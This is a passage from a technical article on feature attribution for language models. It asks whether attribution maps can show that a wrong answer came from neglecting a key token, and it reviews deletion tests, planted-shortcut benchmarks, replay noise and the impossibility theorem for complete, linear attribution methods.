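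However, the test for being grounded is easy to pass. If the scores were random, the target sound would exceed the clip's average in about half of cases, so even with a figure of 70%, the model may have made little use of the sound in many answers. The scores also cover only the audio, so a model that ignored the key token "before" in "Do dog sounds happen before door sounds?" could still count as grounded.

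The last column of the table covers cases in which the answer was grounded but the target sound's attribution favoured the wrong answer, which made up 23.6% to 38.6% of all cases. Morais and colleagues' table caption limits this category to wrong answers that the target sound supported, but their appendix includes any answer, right or wrong, for which the target sound pushed the model away from the truth. The numbers more likely follow the appendix's definition, because the shares add up to 100% even though the caption leaves no category for a sound that opposed the model's own answer. If so, some of the answers in the column are right, and it is not a percentage of errors.

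Errors about the order of sounds look like misinterpretation, while errors about whether a sound was present look more like underweighting. When two sounds occurred in the order asked about, they pushed the models towards "yes" in right answers (a net score of +0.166) and very slightly towards "no" in wrong ones (−0.026). When the sound asked about was present, it favoured "yes" in both groups, but its net score fell from +0.420 in right answers to +0.098 in wrong ones. Part of each drop occurs because the total is lower when a model answers "no".

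The comparison within each model is also consistent with some wrong answers coming from neglect of the target. Raising the target's share of attribution by 0.1 multiplied the odds of a right answer by 1.06 to 1.34, depending on the model. But for Audio Flamingo Next and Qwen3-Omni, Morais and colleagues also report a higher average share on wrong answers than on right ones. They don't reconcile these results, so the direction of the relationship is uncertain for those two models.

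A more serious weakness appeared when the researchers edited clips so that the correct answer changed, for example by reversing the order of two sounds. Qwen3-Omni changed its answer in 45.9% of cases and Audio Flamingo Next in only 22.8%. This is like changing "clocks" to "paintings" in the museum question and getting the same number back more than half the time. The right sounds received a good deal of attribution, but the models' answers often didn't depend on them in the way the question required.

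### Image regions and false claims

Similar comparisons exist for attention weights, although these are a less reliable guide to what influenced an answer. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied models that answer questions about images, using pictures in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The models' deeper layers gave this region much more attention than the rest of the picture, whether the answer was right or wrong. This does not show that the region received equal attention in both cases.

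Liu and colleagues suggest that the language part of a vision-language model can override what the image part supplies. In one of their examples, the deeper layers attended to the correct region of the image, but the model falsely connected "Logitech" with "nano receiver", probably because these words often occur together in its training text.

They also darkened the parts of each picture that had received little attention, which raised the share of exactly correct answers by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. In some of the errors, the region probably had too little influence despite the high attention, because emphasising it should not have helped if the models had already made full use of it. The gain could also have come from removing distractions. Four of the eight models, including the one that improved most, received pictures darkened according to another model's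 attention, so their improvement isn't evidence about their own attention.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) uses prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?", where X is false. The right answer is "yes", because the question is about the speaker's belief. All ten models tested gave X a larger share of their attention when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine of them, even after adjusting for the length of X. The models may have been judging whether X was true instead of whether the speaker believed it. The attention measure averages over all heads and layers, so it can't confirm that explanation, but it doesn't support the idea that the models overlooked X.

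### Relations that fade inside the model

If a model has read the right words but still answers wrongly, the error must arise in how it uses them. Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, looked for where this happens in three language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used prompts like "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", which a model should complete with "George Orwell". To do so, it has to work out that the first pair is a book and its author, then apply that relation to *1984*.

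To exclude errors caused by lack of knowledge, the researchers kept an analogy only if the model could name both authors when asked directly. They also dropped analogies that the model could complete without seeing "Jane Austen", since those don't require reasoning about the first pair. From the rest, they took 500 right and 500 wrong completions per model.

They then blocked the final position of the prompt from drawing on earlier ones. Blocking "Jane Austen" or "1984" in the middle and upper layers often changed the output, whether the model had got the analogy right or wrong, so both names influenced the wrong answers. Blocking "as" in the early and middle layers also had a strong effect on the wrong answers.

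Lee and colleagues examined what the model had stored at these positions by copying the internal vector from a position into a different prompt, which led the model to describe it in words. They checked whether the description mentioned something closely related to the name, and whether it mentioned the relation, such as "author of". Information about the names was present through the middle and upper layers in both right and wrong cases, but information about the relation was much scarcer in the wrong cases. An attribution map of the prompt could therefore strongly highlight "Jane Austen" without revealing the problem, because a single score for the name doesn't separate information about who she is from information about how she is related to *Persuasion*.

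Two further experiments tested whether supplying the relation would correct the answer. The researchers first replaced the opening pair with a pair from an analogy that the model had completed correctly, such as another book and its author. This corrected 32.3% to 38.4% of the errors, depending on the model. For the remaining errors, they copied the vector for the second name, such as "Jane Austen", to the position of "as", which corrected 25.9% to 38.1% of them. Together, the two steps corrected about 50% to 62% of all the errors.

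This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of averages, because the researchers changed something and the answer improved. But it probably overstates how many errors come from a missing relation. The researchers tried many combinations of layers for the copied vector and reported the one that worked best. Replacing the opening pair also changes the prompt's wording, so some answers may have improved only because the new pair was more familiar.

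A model that gives a wrong answer can also have the right one in its internal vectors. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) tests this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from those vectors. In one setting, a probe on the final layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of the trials in which the model had chosen a wrong candidate, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The model must have taken in the relevant words to have that information. But a probe can pick up information that the rest of the network doesn't use, so this result shows that the answer was available but not that it influenced the output.

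### A familiar name without the facts

Recognising a key token can itself lead to an error, as in an example from Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The paper traces the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, by following how features strengthen or weaken one another on the way to the output. Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable concepts.

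By default, a circuit in the model leads it to decline to answer. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, a question about a familiar subject activates features that inhibit this circuit, so the model answers. The mechanism misfires when a name in the question is familiar but the model lacks the specific information needed to answer. The features still inhibit the circuit, and the model makes up an answer.

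Sify's *AI hallucinations are a lie* describes one such case. A researcher asked Claude to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. The model answered "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not co-author. The model had recognised him as an AI researcher and produced a plausible paper from his field.

The model used the key token in this question, which is the name. If a developer mapped the error with the start of a refusal as the contrast token, "Karpathy" would probably be deep red, because recognising the name suppressed the refusal. A model that could name his papers correctly would need to rely on the name just as heavily, so the developer would be wrong to conclude that this model gave it too much weight. The model's fault was to treat a familiar name as evidence that it could answer, and strengthening the name's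 influence could well make this worse.

Developers can sometimes find where such an error arises without tracing a model's features. *Failing to See or Failing to Know* (Vo, Vazhentsev et al., 2026) does this by using follow-up questions about images. In one example, a model wrongly said that an insect in a picture was native to the East Coast of North America. When asked whether the picture showed a Pale Tussock Moth, a species native to Europe and Asia, it correctly said yes. To pass the paper's recognition test, a model must also reject three wrong names, so a model that always says yes fails.

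If the model passes, Vo and colleagues repeat the original question with the name included. A right answer then suggests that the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture, while another wrong answer suggests that it lacked the fact. All four models they tested made some errors before recognition and others after it. They caution that these categories describe how a model behaves on their tests and don't establish the cause of each error.

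The same approach would work for the museum prompt. A developer could ask the model which objects the question is about, and then how many clocks are in the list. If the model answers "clocks" and "two", it can read the noun and find the number, although it may have failed to do so the first time.

### Why neglect looks common in other studies

These results don't refute the finding that neglect is common in instruction-following errors, partly because the tasks differ. A model told to avoid commas can write fluent text while ignoring the instruction, so neglect is an easy mistake. In a ProsQA puzzle, by contrast, the facts are the only basis for choosing an option, and DiffuGPT-M had trained on 17,886 such puzzles, so it had ample opportunity to learn which tokens matter.

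Different measures can also label the same token differently. Suppose that "clocks" receives twice the average attribution in a prompt, but would need three times the average to outweigh "nine". The answer is grounded by the standard used for the sound clips, but a person who sees the attribution map and knows the right answer might call "clocks" underweighted. Both descriptions would be accurate, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model had used the key token.

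Some evidence with a proper comparison links errors to reliance on the wrong source of information. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a probe to determine whether an answer came from the text in the prompt or from the model's memory. Relying on a misleading text when the answer required memory increased errors by up to about 70%, while relying on memory when the answer was in the text increased them by about 30%. The probe distinguishes between sources of information, not individual words, so it doesn't show that neglecting a particular noun causes errors. But the results suggest that what a model relies on can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, at least when the prompt and the model's memory conflict.

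The most direct way to test the diagnosis for instruction-following would be to map right answers to the same kinds of prompts, without telling the annotators which answers were right. This would be hard to conceal, because the map includes the answer so far and a misplaced comma is easy to spot. The annotators could instead see only the scores for the instruction, with the signs removed. If they labelled far fewer of the right answers than of the wrong ones as underweighting a relevant token, the diagnosis would be much more convincing.

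## Tests of whether the maps are right

Comparing maps of right and wrong answers is only useful if the maps are faithful, meaning that their scores match what the model relied on. Researchers mainly check this by deleting the tokens that a map highlights and measuring how the output changes, or by training a model to depend on a particular word and seeing whether the map highlights it. Both tests can provide good evidence that a highlighted token influenced the output, but they provide much less evidence about whether the model neglected the tokens that a map leaves white.

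### Deleting the highest-scoring tokens

If a map is faithful, deleting its highest-scoring tokens should change the prediction more than deleting random ones. Liu and colleagues tested their Jacobian Scopes this way. They replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how much the log-probability of the correct next word changed each time. They summarised the three results as the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC):

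AOPC = Σᵢ ½ (kᵢ₊₁ − kᵢ)(Δᵢ + Δᵢ₊₁)

Here kᵢ is the share of tokens deleted and Δᵢ is the resulting change in log-probability. In an invented passage of 100 tokens, suppose that deleting the top 5, 10 and 20 tokens changes the log-probability by −4, −6 and −10. The AOPC is then

½ × 0.05 × (−4 − 6) + ½ × 0.10 × (−6 − 10) = −0.25 − 0.80 = −1.05

If deleting random tokens changes the log-probability by −1, −1.5 and −2.5 instead, the AOPC is about −0.26. A more negative score is better. Most of the score comes from the heavier deletions, so a method can do well even if its highest-scoring token is wrong. That is a drawback for diagnosing errors, which often depends on one or two words.

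Liu and colleagues used 1,000 passages from each of two datasets. In one, LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a story passage, which people can do only if they read the whole passage. In the other, it has to predict the last word of an English translation of a German talk. The table shows the scores for LAMBADA, each with a standard error of 0.01 or 0.02.

| Model | Random | Integrated Gradients | Gradient × input | Semantic Scope | Temperature Scope | Fisher Scope |
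|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 1B | −0.26 | −1.10 | −1.28 | −1.30 | −1.32 | −1.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | −0.35 | −1.71 | −1.72 | −1.68 | −1.86 | −1.77 |
| Gemma-3 1B | −0.42 | −0.64 | −1.56 | −1.64 | −1.66 | −1.67 |
| LLaMA-3.2 3B | −0.23 | −0.67 | −1.12 | −1.16 | −1.17 | −1.17 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.29 | −1.39 | −1.39 | −1.34 | −1.55 | −1.41 |
| Gemma-3 4B | −0.29 | −1.43 | −1.70 | −1.78 | −1.78 | −1.81 |

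Nearly every method did far better than random deletion, which is good evidence that the highlighted tokens influence the output. The differences between most of the methods were much smaller. Across both datasets, Fisher Scope matched or beat the better of the two older methods in all 12 comparisons, by at most 0.11. Liu and colleagues write that Jacobian Scopes match or exceed the older methods, but Semantic Scope did worse than gradient × input in six of the 12 comparisons.

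The older methods might also have done better in their usual form. Liu and colleagues reduced each token's scores to the length of a vector, which removes the sign. A token that lowers the probability of the correct word can then rank as highly as one that raises it, even though deleting the first would make the correct word more likely.

Integrated Gradients did particularly badly on some models, and Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. The gradients are large near the start of the path from the all-zero baseline, where the embeddings are about 1% of their real size, and they fall mostly on the first few tokens, whatever the text is about. These gradients dominate the average over the path. In the sentence about a person's politics, they obscured the word "Columbia", which Semantic Scope had picked out.

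Fisher and Temperature Scope did well here without using a target token. Liu and colleagues conclude from this that the tokens that matter for the whole set of predictions also drive each prediction. But deleting these tokens may simply damage the passage so much that every sensible continuation becomes less likely, in which case a method could do well without identifying what favours one word over another.

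Suppose that, on the museum prompt, the model gives "nine" a probability of 0.45 and "two" a probability of 0.10, and that deleting one token reduces these to 0.045 and 0.010. The log-probability of "nine" falls by 2.3, so the token looks important. But "nine" is still 4.5 times as probable as "two", and the logit difference is still 1.5, so the token doesn't help explain why the model preferred the wrong number.

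The test by Liu and colleagues tracks the correct word even when the model would have chosen another, so a good result doesn't show that a method can explain wrong answers. To test that, researchers would have to measure how the logit difference between the wrong token and the right one changes. The masking test by Tan and colleagues comes closer, since it removes tokens until the wrong answer is no longer the model's first choice.

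### Testing the low scores too

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a second measure, the linear datamodeling score, because deleting only the highest-scoring tokens can't show whether a map gave a low score to a token that mattered. They delete random sets of tokens and add up the scores of the remaining tokens to predict each deletion's effect. They then rank the deletions by predicted and by actual effect and calculate the correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they match perfectly.

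In principle, this measure penalises a map that misses a noun, but the penalty can be small. In the museum formula, ablating one token at a time gives +2 to "nine" and 0 to each of the two mentions of "clocks", while Integrated Gradients gives +2 to "nine" and −0.5 to each "clocks". Over the eight ways to keep or delete these three words, the correlation is about 0.92 for the ablation scores and 0.96 for Integrated Gradients.

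A map that shows no influence for the noun would do almost as well as one that shows its influence correctly, because "nine" accounts for most of the differences between the eight cases. Deleting only the top token wouldn't distinguish the two maps either, because "nine" ranks first in both. To check whether the model neglected the key noun, editing that noun is more informative than averaging over the whole prompt.

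### Text the model was never trained on

Deletion tests also face the objection that the edited text is unlike anything in the model's training data. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) discusses two versions of this objection. The older one is that when a model does worse on edited text, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strange input caused the drop. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing for a single trained model, because the edit unambiguously caused the change in that model's prediction.

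Hase and colleagues argue that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but the model's output on text unlike that data depends partly on chance factors such as the random numbers it started training with. Their example is BERT, an early transformer, trained to classify single words as positive or negative. Replacing the word with a mask symbol creates an input that never occurred in the training data. The word's importance is the difference between the model's predictions for the word and for the mask, and training did nothing to determine the prediction for the mask.

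The LAMBADA results suggest the problem could be serious for language models too. If the published scores follow the formula as written, an AOPC of −1.32 corresponds to an average change of −8.8 in log-probability. That makes the correct word about 6,600 times less probable, compared with about six times less for random deletion. Some of this drop must come from lost information, but language models are also probably never trained on all-zero embeddings, so the test can't separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar input.

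Strange text can also leave a prediction unchanged when it should change. Feng and colleagues found that people became less accurate on their shortened questions, while the models kept their original answers. If a developer deletes "clocks" from the museum question and the model still answers "nine" with the same confidence, the model may not have used the noun, or it may just be overconfident about incomplete questions.

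One proposed remedy is to fill the gap with many plausible words and average the results, which keeps the text natural. Another is to delete the words from the training data and train a new model. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) points out that the new model may reach the same accuracy by using different words. A map that correctly identified the words the first model used would then look wrong.

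Hase and colleagues propose training the model to handle deletions. For every training text, they add a copy that keeps only a random 5% to 50% of its tokens, with the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text classification datasets and made the models much more robust to deletion. However, developers can't use this method to explain an error made by an existing model, because they would have to train a different model, which might not make the same error.

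Their experiments give another reason for caution about deletion scores. They measured how confident a model remained when they kept only the highlighted tokens, and how much confidence it lost when they removed those tokens. With equal computing time, only one method consistently beat a random search for the best-scoring set of tokens, and that method was also a search. Integrated Gradients and LIME, a widely used form of random-group ablation, did not. A search that optimises a deletion score directly will do well on it, so a high score isn't independent evidence that the explanation is right.

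### Noise from running the same text again

Deletion and replacement tests assume that the difference between two runs comes from the edit. Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how far this holds when researchers edit a token in the model's own answer. In such experiments, they cut the answer at a token, replace the token with an alternative, let the model finish both versions several times, and compare how often the results are correct:

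credit = (share correct with the original token) − (share correct with the alternative)

Running the two versions usually involves feeding the text up to the cut back into the model as a new prompt. The model's internal numbers then differ slightly from the original ones, because computers round after each addition and the order of the additions varies with how the software groups the work. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks, and so change the rest of the answer.

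Matteson studied answers to school mathematics problems and chose tokens where the log-probabilities of the two most likely candidates were less than 1 apart. He first continued from the internal state the software had saved while the model wrote the answer. He then repeated this run to measure the ordinary noise, and finally ran the test from the text alone. All three runs used the same random seeds.

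For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with four continuations of each version, feeding in the text changed whether the credit was positive, negative or zero for 33.8% of 636 tokens. Repeating the first run did so for 15.1%. Across six setups with three models, the first rate was 14 to 28 percentage points higher than the second. These figures count tokens that had nonzero credit in at least one run. Counting only tokens with nonzero credit in the first run reduces the difference for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 18.7 to 11.7 points.

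Most of the changes were to or from zero. With four continuations, every credit is a multiple of 0.25, so a single answer that changes from right to wrong can turn +0.25 into 0. Credit switched between positive and negative for only 3.9% of tokens, and the noise mostly cancelled out in averages. But it affected which tokens looked critical. When Matteson selected tokens with a credit of at least 0.5 in either direction, the sets chosen with the saved state and with the text alone shared 68% of their combined tokens. Two runs from the saved state shared 84%.

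With software that always adds numbers in the same order, all three runs gave identical results for all 395 tokens tested. Matteson recommends this remedy, although he develops a tool for saving model states, which would be an alternative. He tested one set of problems and deliberately chose close decisions, so the study's rates don't apply to tokens in general.

For maps of a prompt, the noise is probably a smaller problem. Feeding in the text usually changed the next token's log-probability by less than 0.05, far less than the museum prompt's logit difference of 1.5. Noise could still explain very small ablation scores, or any conclusion that depends on whether a long answer turns out right. Tan and colleagues rely on such a test when they accept a contrast token only if it leads to a correct answer. Their minimum logit difference of 1 excludes many close decisions, but Matteson found that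 the noise did not decline as the gap between the candidates approached 1. Repeating each test several times, as Clarke and colleagues did with 100 runs per deletion, protects better against noise.

### Planting a word that decides the answer

Nobody knows in advance which words matter to an ordinary model, and maps of the same prediction often disagree. On one film review, four common methods variously gave the word "eastwood" the highest, the lowest and a middling score. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) use this example in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* to explain why they trained models for which they knew which words mattered.

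One test used three sets of texts that a model had to sort into two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. Altered copies of some texts were added, enlarging each set by 20%. In the simplest version, each copy contained one of two new symbols at a random position, and the symbol alone determined the label. A positive review with the "negative" symbol was therefore labelled negative. In a second version, the symbol determined the label only if another symbol was also present. In a third, the order of two symbols determined the label.

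Two checks confirmed that the models used the symbols. Models trained with the altered copies classified new texts containing the symbols with at least 99.7% accuracy. Models trained only on the original texts got 50% of the same texts right, no better than guessing, so nothing else in these texts revealed the label. A faithful map should therefore rank the symbols highest.

The table shows results for a set of short film reviews. Each number is the average share of the planted symbols that a method ranked first when there was one symbol, or in the top two when there was a pair.

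| Method | BERT, one symbol | BERT, symbol in context | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one symbol | LSTM, symbol in context | LSTM, ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gradient × input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME, 3,000 random maskings | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

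No method was best for both kinds of model. The gradient norm was almost perfect for BERT but found only about half of the paired symbols for the LSTM. Integrated Gradients ranked a single symbol first in every case for the LSTM, but in only 29% of cases for BERT. Using BERT's mask symbol as the baseline raised this to 71%, while using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made no difference. Integrated Gradients can evidently miss the word a transformer depends on, despite the mathematical arguments for the method.

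If an attribution method does well in these experiments on a similar model and a similar kind of cue, the experiments support the claim that a model relied on the wrong token. A developer can't safely assume the result holds for a different model. Bastings and colleagues tested only two-class classification of English text, and trained each model once. They didn't test AttnLRP, which dates from 2024, so their figures don't show how reliable the maps by Tan and colleagues are.

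Even a map that highlights both symbols can't show how the model combines them. In the ordered-pair experiment, the same two symbols indicate one class in one order and the other class in the reverse order, but the map's colours could be identical for both. Someone trying to fix the model would need to know the rule it uses to combine the symbols, as well as which symbols matter.

### When the original content becomes useless

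Zhou and colleagues made sure that models had to use the planted feature by assigning labels to beer reviews at random. They then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative, so only the articles gave information about the label. An LSTM-based model with an attention layer reached over 97% accuracy, but the articles received only 8.6% of the attention, slightly more than their 7.9% share of the words. Across 11 training runs, the articles received an average of 10.3% of the attention.

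All the other words together received about 90%. A reader of the attention map could reasonably conclude that the model had judged the review by its content, when it had learned to rely on the choice between "a" and "the". The result concerns attention weights in an older type of model. The map makes the model seem to use words that it ignores, whereas the usual worry is that a map makes a model seem to neglect nouns that it uses.

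Zhou and colleagues ran a similar experiment with bird photographs. They changed the images of one class, for example by adding a watermark, and tested maps on models with at least 95% accuracy. SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, did best, but only 69% of its attribution fell on the changed areas, which made up 40% of the image on average. Ideally, the figure would have been close to 100%.

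The maps also revealed the watermark's influence more easily when it was present than when it was absent. If a watermark always means "tern", a model can infer from its absence that the bird is something else, but the map has nothing in the picture to highlight. Errors in text could have a similar cause, for instance if a model treats a prompt without the word "not" as permission to do something. A map of the prompt would then have no obvious word to highlight.

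Zhou and colleagues recommend testing a map before using it on a real problem, by training a model that is certain to use a known feature and checking that the map identifies that feature. This is sensible for developers who can train a copy of their model, though success with one feature doesn't guarantee success with others.

### Recognising a word the model ignores

To test a diagnosis of neglect, researchers need a model that they know ignores a certain word or feature. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used such image models. In one task, the model estimates a child's stage of development from an X-ray of the hand. Adebayo and colleagues added a hospital tag to the training images of children before puberty, so that a model could learn to use the tag instead of the bones.

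They confirmed each model's behaviour by adding the tag to new images. A model counted as dependent on the tag if the tag changed its prediction to "before puberty" in more than 85% of cases, and as normal if this happened in fewer than 10%. They could then compare maps of the same tagged image from a model that used the tag and a model that mostly ignored it.

The feature attribution methods, which included Integrated Gradients, sometimes wrongly indicated that a normal model depended on the tag. This kind of error could affect both diagnoses, because a map may highlight an unimportant word or the key noun even if the model didn't rely on it. The researchers could detect visible features such as the tag when they knew what to look for. A blurred background was harder to detect, and maps of images without the planted feature did not reliably show that a model depended on it.

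Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to judge whether models were fit for use. When people weren't told in advance what the problem might be, none of the explanations tested helped them detect it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper that also evaluates explanations without such notice, argues, however, that some of them may be effective. The difficulty of finding an unknown cause applies mainly to searches for an irrelevant word that caused an error, because the developer often doesn't know which word to check, as they would when looking for a neglected noun.

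Bastings and colleagues tested for the opposite mistake, in which a word that the model used looks neglected. For BERT with a single planted symbol, Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline ranked some other token above the deciding symbol in 71% of cases, so a low rank for a key noun on such a map would be weak evidence that the model neglected it. With the gradient norm, the figure was about 1%, which would make a low rank much more informative. But a unique symbol that settles the answer alone is probably easier to detect than an ordinary noun that matters only in combination with other words. According to *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), even a score of zero doesn't generally imply that changing the feature would leave the output the same.

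Tests on recent language models often put the evidence in the prompt without training the model to depend on it. Pramanik and colleagues, who developed the curvature-based method HETA, made 2,000 prompts that each join a passage from a story to a passage containing the answer to a science question. In one, the science passage explains that photosynthesis occurs mainly in the leaves, and the question asks where it occurs. Their score is the attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the attribution on the story, so higher is better.

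A model could answer this question from memory, in which case a faithful map would not highlight the science passage. The test therefore measures whether a map agrees with what a person would expect the model to use, which may not be what it did use. The science passage also comes last, just before the question, which favours methods that give high scores to recent words. Pramanik and colleagues say that the attributions in each prompt add up to 1, so the difference can't exceed 1, but they report scores from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA.

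A better test of neglect would be to train two copies of a language model on prompts like the museum example. The first copy's questions would always ask about the last item in the list, so copying the last number would always work. The second copy's questions would ask about any item. Training alone doesn't guarantee that the first copy ignores the noun in the question and the second uses it, so researchers would check this by replacing the noun. If a method left "clocks" white for the first copy but clearly coloured it for the second, a white noun on the method's other maps would be much better evidence of neglect.

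## What theory says a map cannot establish

Tests with planted words show how often a particular method goes wrong on a particular model. Other problems would remain even if the software calculated every score exactly. Suppose a developer maps the museum error and "clocks" in the question scores close to zero. That score has at least five possible explanations, and only one is that the model ignored the word.

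### Why a key noun can score near zero

The developer's first guess may be right. If the model always copies the last number in the list, "clocks" has no effect and zero is the correct score. But a noun can also score zero because the prompt repeats it, and the model can still use one mention when the other is removed.

A noun can also influence the answer and still have a contrastive score of zero, if it raises the logits of the target token and the contrast token by the same amount. Suppose that "clocks" raises the logit of "nine" from 5.5 to 7.5 and the logit of "two" from 4.0 to 6.0. The difference is 1.5 with or without the noun, so the score is zero. But without the noun, both logits might fall below that of "fifteen", the total number of objects, and the model would then give a different answer.

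Contrastive maps are designed to leave out such effects. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) uses the example of a hiring decision. An explanation of why a company chose one applicant over another may not mention a relevant degree that both have, although neither might have been considered without it. In the museum example, the cancellation is still a fault, because the noun should favour "two", but it would be wrong to say that the noun had no effect on the model. Separate maps for the two logits would reveal the effect, as would a map with "fifteen" as the contrast token.

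If the model reasons before it answers, it can copy information from the noun into the text it generates. It might write, "I need the number of clocks. The list ends with nine, so the answer is nine." When it generates the last word, it can take the noun from its own first sentence. "Clocks" in the question may then score close to zero, although the model wouldn't have written that first sentence without it.

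*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a case like this from a mathematics problem. Attributing the answer directly to the prompt gave too little weight to two sentences with information the model needed. CAGE, a method that also traces influence through the sentences the model generated before the answer, attributed the answer to every important sentence in the prompt.

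Positive and negative relevance can cancel when summed within a single token, as in Tan and colleagues' method. For example, the numbers that represent "clocks" as something countable might contribute +0.8, because they make the model more likely to copy the nearest number, while those that identify it as a clock contribute −0.8. The total would be zero. Adding the absolute values would give 1.6, which a developer could compare with the same figure for other tokens, but it wouldn't show which answer the noun made more likely.

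### Neglect is an omission

Even if the model did ignore the noun, deleting the noun can't show that ignoring it caused the error. If a night watchman sleeps through a burglary, sending him home beforehand would have made no difference. His sleeping may still have mattered, because the relevant comparison is with a watchman who stayed awake.

An invented formula makes the problem exact:

D = 2w − c × b × k

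Here w is 1 if "nine" is in the prompt, and k is 1 if "clocks" is in the question. c is the weight the model gives to the noun, and b is 1 if the model can match each noun in the list with its number and 0 if it can't. A model that ignores the noun has c = 0, so D = 2 and it answers "nine". Deleting "clocks" changes k from 1 to 0 but leaves D at 2.

The claim that neglect caused the error concerns c, not k. If b = 1, raising c to 3 reduces D to −1, and the model answers "two". If b = 0, D stays at 2 however large c becomes. Deletion has no effect in either case, so it can't show whether more weight on the noun would have prevented the error.

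Swapping the noun can link the model's neglect of it to the errors, which deleting it cannot do, because a swap changes the right answer. A model that answers "nine" whether the question is about paintings, clocks or coins gets two of the three wrong, and it can't correct both unless its answer depends on the noun.

The swap still doesn't show whether the model gives the noun too little weight or can't match nouns with numbers. To find out, researchers have to change the model itself, as some repair experiments do. If the model answers "four" to the question about paintings, it does use the noun, so its mistake about the clocks needs another explanation, such as confusion between clocks and coins.

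### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves a limit on what anyone can infer from any attribution method that is both complete and linear, such as Integrated Gradients or SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus the average output on the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model.

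The theorem also makes two assumptions about the model and its input:

- The feature can vary continuously within some neighbourhood of its present value, and at least part of the baseline lies outside that neighbourhood.
- The model could be any member of a rich class. For any behaviour inside the neighbourhood, the class must include models that combine it with every function made of two straight-line pieces outside. Neural networks of moderate size can do this.

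Suppose that a reader wants to know which of two behaviours the model shows in the neighbourhood, such as whether its output is flat or rises with the feature. The reader may use any rule, including a random one, but can see only the attributions. Sensitivity is the probability of recognising a rising model, and specificity is the probability of recognising a flat one, each taken for the model in the class on which the rule does worst. The theorem states that

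specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin and ignoring the attributions gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so in the worst case no rule based on the attributions does better than guessing.

A model with a single feature z shows why. Let z be 1 for the current input and 0 for the baseline, and let the neighbourhood run from 0.8 to 1.2. Because z is the only feature, completeness requires its score to equal f(1) − f(0), where f is the model's output.

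| Model | Output between z = 0.8 and z = 1.2 | f(1) | f(0) | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | Rises from −1 to +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | Flat at 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Models A and B have the same score but behave differently near the input, while A and C behave identically there but have different scores. Suppose a reader who sees a score of 0 guesses "rising" with probability p. The guess is right for B with probability p and right for A with probability 1 − p, and these two probabilities always add up to 1.

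The same construction works for any score and any two behaviours, because changing the function away from the input can produce any score without changing how the function behaves near the input. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features. If a model depends on only one feature, that feature gets the score it would get if it were the model's only feature.

This undermines the common inference that a feature with an attribution near zero has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the measured benefit of treatment. A developer makes the same inference when they assume that the model did not use a noun shown in white on an Integrated Gradients map.

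The theorem limits how much a reader can learn about the model's behaviour from a method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Such methods do exist, and Integrated Gradients is one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) therefore overstates the theorem when it summarises it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at the same time.

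The result also concerns the worst model in a class, so it doesn't show that a map of a particular trained model is wrong. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They used attributions to predict how changing a feature by up to 10% of its range would affect the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but all the methods were close to guessing on the images.

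None of these datasets contained text, where the relevant change is usually from one word to another. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the proof would also work for features with discrete values, provided there are more than a few, and they extend it to groups of features, such as all the numbers in an embedding. A score of zero for "clocks" therefore does not, in general, guarantee anything about what happens when "paintings" replaces it.

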